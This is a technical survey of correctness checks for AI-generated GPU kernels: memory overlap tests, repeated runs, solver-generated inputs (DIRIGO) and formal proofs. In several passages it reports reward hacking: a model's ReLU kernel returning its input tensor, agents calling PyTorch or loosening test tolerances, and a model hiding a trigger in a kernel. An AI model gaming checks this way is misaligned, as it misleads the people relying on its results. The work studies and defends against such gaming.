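Copying an input to a new address doesn't change its values, so a kernel that returns its last output regardless of the address still passes. To catch this, the harness must also change the values and check some of the timed outputs. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, makes both new inputs and new addresses optional.

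A harness can also check whether the output shares memory with another tensor. Each contiguous tensor occupies a range of addresses, and two ranges overlap if each begins before the other ends. This check would have caught GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut even on inputs with no negative numbers. The shortcut ran too fast to have copied its input, so it must have returned the input tensor itself.

Operations such as transposing a tensor share memory with their input by design, so the harness should reject an overlap only if the reference has none. The check also doesn't catch the empty kernel in the lower-triangular trial, because no other tensor was using block 3 when the kernel received it. Correct kernels receive recycled blocks all the time, so a reused address isn't evidence of a fault.

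| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of the inputs | A kernel that alters the inputs so that the reference agrees with it | Answers left in memory |
| New values on every trial | Outputs stored from an earlier trial | A copy of the current reference output |
| Output memory filled with NaN | Positions that the kernel never writes | Copied answers, or zeros that the program writes first |
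| Output checked for overlap | A returned input, or the reference's output while it is still in use | Blocks that the reference has freed |
| Inputs compared with a clean copy | Accidental or deliberate changes to the inputs | Changes that the kernel reverses before it returns |
| Reference and kernel in separate processes | Reuse of memory that the reference freed | Skipped positions that fall within the tolerance |
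| Repeated runs compared bit for bit | Garbage that varies between runs | The same stale answer on every run |

The test should compare inputs as raw bytes, because a NaN doesn't equal itself. It should also compare the network's weights if the kernel can write to them.

Process isolation protects the reference output from the kernel only if the two run in different processes. *SOL-ExecBench* runs each submission in its own process so that one submission can't affect the next. It prepares the reference outputs separately, then transfers them to the process that runs the kernel. It would be safer to delay that transfer until the kernel has finished.

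Another approach removes the reference altogether. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs the generated kernel in a working AI framework, where later computations use its output across thousands of calls. Stale results quickly make the numbers diverge, and the model then fails an accuracy test. If the original operation isn't running beside the kernel, there is also no reference answer for it to pick up. The drawback is that small or rare kernel errors may hardly change the model's overall accuracy.

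### When repeated runs disagree

*Case Study* (2026), by the AI company Wafer, describes a kernel that returned garbage and still passed. Wafer's agent had written the kernel for AMD's MI300X chip to combine a linear layer, dropout and softmax. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of on-chip memory per group of threads, 256 more than the hardware allows. The software in use at the time raised no error, and the kernel returned after 0.020 milliseconds, an apparent speedup of 105 times.

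The output passed because the correct values, around 0.00006, were far below the tolerance of 0.001. The speed was impossible because reading the layer's 1.07-gigabyte weight matrix in 0.020 milliseconds would require about ten times the chip's memory bandwidth.

Wafer's new check runs the kernel several times on the same inputs and requires the outputs to be bit-identical. It catches this kernel because the garbage changes from run to run. It wouldn't catch an empty kernel whose output memory already holds the same correct answer on every run, and it rejects some correct kernels whose threads add numbers in a varying order.

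The MI300X kernel finished so quickly that it may not have written any output. If so, filling the output with NaN beforehand would have exposed the failure on the first run. If it wrote garbage, that would have replaced the NaNs, and the repeated runs would still have been necessary. The two checks work well together, particularly if the harness changes the fill value between runs.

### Recurrent networks that remember earlier calls

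A network can be designed to carry data from one call to the next. In the original KernelBench, some recurrent networks kept their hidden state, the record of what they had read so far, in the `Model` object after a call ended.

Suppose such a network halves its state, adds the input and returns the result. If the state starts at 0 and the input is always 1, the first three calls return 1, 1.5 and 1.75. A correct kernel that has had one warm-up call returns 1.5, while a reference without a warm-up returns 1, so the harness rejects the kernel. Comparing repeated runs would also raise a false alarm.

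METR's repair and the KernelBench revision made the state an explicit input, and the revised networks also return their new state as an output. The harness can therefore copy the state, randomise it and check it like any other tensor.

### Time and memory

KernelBench's ReLU task, with its 6.4-gigabyte tensor, gives a fairly demanding estimate of the costs. At an H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, the minimum times per trial are:

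| Step | Data moved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 12.9 GB | 3.8 ms |
| Fill the output with NaN | 6.4 GB | 1.9 ms |
| Compare the input with a clean copy | 12.9 GB | 3.8 ms |

Together these steps take longer than PyTorch's ReLU (6.97 milliseconds), but they add only about 0.05 seconds over five trials. By comparison, Lange and colleagues report that compiling a single CUDA kernel takes a minute or more. The harness has to do these steps outside the timed part of a run, or they will distort the speed measurement.

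Memory can be a tighter limit. The input, a clean copy and the two outputs take up 25.8 gigabytes, about a third of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100. For larger tasks, the harness can keep the clean copy in the computer's main memory or regenerate the input from its seed.

Separate processes add start-up time. *Painless reproducible evaluation of LLM generated GPU kernels* describes an isolated evaluation of 1,000 kernels that took an hour on four GPUs, or about 14 seconds of GPU time per kernel.

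PyTorch's allocator can also put kernels that allocate their own memory at a disadvantage. On tasks that use more than half of the GPU's memory, it may hold on to so much freed memory that these kernels run short, according to *SOL-ExecBench*. Turning off the allocator's reuse would release that memory, but every new tensor would then need a slow request to the driver.

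## Inputs constructed to break a particular kernel

A harness can use the inputs described so far on any kernel written for the same task. A tester who has a kernel's code can also look for a place where it might differ from the reference, then build an input that makes the difference visible.

Some faults are almost impossible to find without constructing an input to trigger them. Suppose a softmax kernel is correct unless a row starts with 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, in which case it returns 1 everywhere. Anyone who reads the code can write a failing input immediately. But a uniform fp32 draw equals each of those numbers about once in 17 million tries, so a random row starts with all three about once in 5 × 10²¹ tries.

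### A sum that stops halfway

Accidental faults can be well hidden too. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes one in a kernel from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer collection. The kernel is for problem 36 of KernelBench's short sequences. That problem applies a transposed convolution with 16 output channels, takes the minimum across the channels at each position, sums the 64 minimums in each column, applies GELU and adds a bias.

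GPU threads often sum a list by repeatedly adding its second half to its first half, element by element. Here, this should reduce 64 partial sums to 32, which a group of 32 threads (a warp) then adds together. The kernel's loop has the wrong stopping condition and skips the step from 64 to 32. The warp therefore adds only the first 32 minimums, so every output uses only half of its column.

Random inputs don't reveal this error because GELU turns both the right and the wrong sum into almost exactly zero. With the benchmark's inputs, the convolution's outputs roughly follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.13. The smallest of 16 such values averages about −0.23. A full column therefore sums to about −14.7 and half a column to about −7.3, and GELU brings both to within a billionth of zero. The error can exceed the original tolerance of 0.01 only if the half-column sum is above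 about −2.7, where GELU returns roughly −0.01.

Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 output locations. The half-column sum never rose above −3.7, and the two programs never differed by more than 0.0005. One run of the task sums 8,192 columns, so if every sampled location was a different column, the simulation covered as many columns as about 49 runs. If the minimums were independent, −2.7 would be more than 11 standard deviations above the average half-column sum. The simulated sums came closer to −2.7 than that would suggest, probably because neighbouring convolution outputs share inputs and weights.

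A tester who knows the formula can expose the fault by making the minimums positive, for example by raising the convolution's bias. If every minimum is 0.1, the correct sum is 6.4 and the kernel's sum is 3.2, and GELU leaves both almost unchanged. A general-purpose rescaling of the inputs might also work. If the convolution's own bias is small, multiplying the inputs by 0.01 shrinks the two sums to about −0.15 and −0.07, and the outputs differ by 0.03.

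### Asking a solver for the input

DIRIGO, a tool that Biberstein and colleagues published in September 2026, searches for such inputs automatically. A random test picks one input and compares every output element. DIRIGO picks one output element and compares it for every possible input, in four steps:

1. It runs both programs on a GPU and records each PyTorch operation and kernel launch. It repeats this with different tensors to check that the sequence of operations stays the same.
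2. It matches the inputs and outputs of the two programs and drops operations that both perform at the start, such as the convolution in problem 36.
3. It turns the remaining code into formulas. The kernel for problem 36 launches about 2.1 million threads, so DIRIGO treats the thread number as an unknown and lets one formula stand for all threads that run the same instructions. Where the code branches on the thread number, it splits the threads into groups. The median kernel needs three.
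4. It picks an output element and substitutes backwards until the element's value is a formula in the inputs alone. It does this for both programs, then asks a solver called Z3 for input values that make the two formulas differ.

For problem 36, let S(h) be the sum of the first h minimums in a column and b the bias. The reference computes GELU(S(64)) + b and the kernel computes GELU(S(32)) + b, so the solver only has to find values that make these differ. DIRIGO then uses the solver to look for a larger difference and runs the original programs on the resulting input to confirm that their outputs differ. If the solver instead proves that no such values exist, the output element is correct for every input, subject to the tool's assumptions.

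Checking a few elements is often enough, because a wrong loop bound affects every column. Of the 226 faults the solver found, 218 showed up at the first element DIRIGO checked. That figure is partly circular, since the tool is most likely to miss faults confined to a few elements. DIRIGO starts with elements written by the first and last threads, where boundary errors tend to appear. One fault affected only about 0.1% of the output. DIRIGO found it after checking 1,289 elements, while checking the output in order had not found it after 9,083.

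### The 600 faulty kernels

Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 kernels from the Sakana collection that implement short sequences of operations and had passed KernelBench's check. It reported 600 (8.6%) as faulty, spread over 68 of the 100 tasks. It found no fault in 3,341 after checking at least five elements of each, ran out of time on 1,175 and couldn't handle 1,872. The 600 make up 15% of the 3,941 kernels for which it reached a result.

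| Fault | Kernels | Also flagged by NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Threads not properly synchronised | 220 | 220 |
| Invalid exchange of values within a warp | 73 | 14 |
| Access outside a tensor, or to memory never written | 81 | 58 |
| Wrong computation | 226 | 3 |
| Total | 600 | 295 |

Only the 226 kernels that compute the wrong thing come with an input shown to produce a wrong answer. The other 374 kernels break the rules of CUDA, for instance by reading a value before another thread is guaranteed to have written it. Such a kernel may work every time on one chip and fail on another. The collection contains many near-copies, and the 226 wrong computations come from at most 13 tasks. For another 221 kernels, the formulas differed but DIRIGO couldn't confirm the difference on the real programs.

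DIRIGO found 97.3% of the 600 faults within two minutes. By default it stops after two minutes of building formulas and four of solving them, so the count leaves out faults that take longer to find. Checking every output element is much slower. The researchers showed that 1,646 kernels are equivalent to the reference at every element. They estimate that 58% of the kernels without a known fault could be checked this way in under an hour, but that the slowest would take seven years.

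### What the formulas leave out

DIRIGO treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. This avoids false alarms when a kernel adds in a different order, but hides rounding errors. DIRIGO would accept the one-pass variance formula in GPT-5.5's normalisation kernel because the formula is algebraically correct. It would also accept a ReLU that turns NaN into zero, because NaN isn't a real number.

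The sequence of operations also can't depend on the data, as it does in GPT-5.5's cumulative-product kernel, which stops once the product reaches zero. DIRIGO works from a recorded run, so its result covers only the shape used in that run.

### Tests written by language models

A language model can also read a kernel and suggest inputs, without these restrictions. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used this method to estimate that KernelBench overstated the share of correct single-operation kernels by 31 percentage points. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini three generated kernels for each task and asked it to look for flaws and write a test for each one. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on all of Sakana's kernels for those tasks.

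The tests used different shapes and memory layouts as well as different values, so the 31 points include kernels that fail only on inputs the benchmark didn't require them to support. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many such kernels there are. The 31-point figure is therefore not comparable with DIRIGO's 8.6%, which comes from different tasks at their original shapes.

Their printed example, a layer-normalisation kernel, is also doubtful. They say it reads uninitialised memory when there are more threads than numbers to add. But in the printed code every thread first stores its partial sum, and a thread with no numbers stores 0, so the extra threads don't affect the result. The loop that adds the partial sums would fail for a different reason if the number of threads weren't a power of two. With six threads, the first pass leaves three partial sums, and the second adds only two of them.

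*Measuring the Checker* examined what a model needs to know to write good tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests to catch 1,154 planted faults, across 30 problems, that KernelBench's own inputs had missed.

| What the test writer knew | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random inputs with a wide range of magnitudes) | 21.6% |
| That tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| The common families of fault, and which magnitudes are safe | 61.0% |
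| The code of ten of the planted faults | 57.3% |

Giving the model a general description of likely faults worked about as well as showing it the faults themselves. *Measuring the Checker* attributes this to the model fitting its inputs too closely to the ten faults it saw. The version that reached 61.0% may look slightly better than it is, because it produced more tests per problem. About 6% of its sets of inputs also made a correct kernel fail.

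A tester who has a large pool of inputs needs only a few well-chosen ones. In the same study, pairs of inputs chosen separately for each problem caught 98.0% of the planted faults in the study's pool, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five random inputs. When the researchers chose the pairs using only half of the faults, the pairs still caught 94.8% of the other half.

Choosing tests based on a kernel's source code doesn't always catch more failures. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) scanned the source of 838 published CUDA kernels for places where certain mistakes could occur, then chose tests that had exposed similar planted faults. These guided tests flagged the same 692 kernels as a fixed set of tests used for every kernel, and took 26.1% less GPU time. For 16 of those kernels, however, the guided tests found a failure only in a 16-bit format, while the fixed set also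 found one in fp32.

Most of the 692 are also weak evidence of bugs. Of the 548 kernels that had passed five random draws, 136 failed in fp32 and another 362 failed only in a 16-bit format. Nearly all of those 362 failed because they would not run in that format, which they may never have been meant to support.

### The case for proof

At a workshop in June 2026, Martínez and Sorensen argued that better tests will never be enough. They found that KernelBench accepted the kernel that skipped half of its outputs, a softmax kernel with a missing synchronisation step, and another softmax kernel that stored every value one position too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, the misplaced values produced errors of up to 0.00065, well above the tolerance of 0.0001.

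The check also rejected a correct kernel. A textbook matrix multiplication, applied to a matrix and a vector, differed from PyTorch by up to 53.5. Each output is a sum of 1,048,576 products and would be around 262,144 with uniform inputs, so the error is about 0.02%. The paper describes the outputs as of order one, which can't be right. More careful summation reduced the difference to 0.03, the gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers near 262,144.

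Varying the shapes and values would catch the faulty softmax kernels. Martínez and Sorensen's stronger argument is about a model that deliberately hides a trigger in its kernel, as in the example with 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A proof can cover every input, which is more than testers can try.

Their proofs use Kuiper, a GPU programming language in which the programmer states what must be true before and after the kernel runs, and at each pass through a loop. For matrix multiplication, the programmer states that after l steps of the loop, the running total equals the sum of the first l products. An automatic checker confirms that this holds at the start, when both are 0, and that each step preserves it. The final total is therefore the complete sum, for any numbers and any number of products. The faulty kernel that writes `acc =` instead of `acc +=` fails at the second step, because its total then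 contains only the second product.

Martínez and Sorensen used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to produce verified kernels for all 100 single operations in KernelBench. Some of the proofs (14 according to the paper's text, 22 according to its table) guarantee exactly the specified floating-point result. The rest show that the kernel would be correct if its arithmetic were exact. A few technical steps about memory access remain unproved.

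### Proof compared with testing

A proof covers every input its specification allows. A Kuiper proof can also cover many sizes and memory layouts at once, but it applies only to code written in Kuiper. *RESOLVE* extends the method to other kernels by having an agent rewrite each one more simply, translate the result into Kuiper and prove the translation correct. Tests then confirm that the original and the translation produce bit-identical outputs. If the translation left out a hidden trigger, those tests would probably miss it too, so the guarantee for the original kernel still depends on the choice of inputs.

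Rounding is also hard to handle in proofs. Kuiper's approximate proofs set no limit on rounding error, so they would allow the one-pass variance formula. Proofs can also be too strict. *RESOLVE* couldn't verify a sigmoid kernel that replaced the exponential with a polynomial, because the two are different functions, however close their values.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, reason about fp32 numbers directly. Their system rejected a ReLU step that returned −0 where the reference returns 0, and a softmax that lost NaN because it used `fmaxf`. But this approach makes the order of addition part of the specification, so a kernel that splits a long sum among threads would presumably fail. Browne and colleagues also assume that both programs use the same exponential function. The system also rejected another version of the ReLU step that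 agreed with the reference on every input, because it couldn't complete the proof.

Proofs take far more time and computation than tests. *RESOLVE* took a median of 143 minutes and 5.7 million input tokens per kernel, and it completed 11 of the 14 kernels it took through the whole process. Browne and colleagues gave models up to five attempts at each of 30 tasks. Claude Opus 5 proved that its kernel matched the reference on all 30, but it also proved the parallel code safe on only 22. GPT-5.6 Terra proved both on 11. Verified kernels can also be slow. *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) reports verified programs as fast as handwritten CUDA, but Martínez and Sorensen say that most of their 100 kernels could be more efficient.

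Someone also has to write the specification, and meeting a weak one proves little. If it only requires an output of the right shape, an empty kernel satisfies it. Martínez and Sorensen's agents sometimes avoided the work by calling PyTorch or writing their own tests with looser tolerances. Kuiper's `admit()` command also accepts a claim without proof, so the researchers search for it and review each kernel by hand. In *RESOLVE*, an agent writes the specification from the reference alone, so the kernel being tested can't influence it. People then check that the specification fully determines the output.

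A specification is usually much shorter than an optimised kernel, and one review of it can cover every kernel written for the same operation. Each new implementation still needs its own proof. Martínez and Sorensen require a kernel to pass KernelBench's tests before their agents attempt a proof, so that the agents don't spend hours on a kernel that a quick test would reject.
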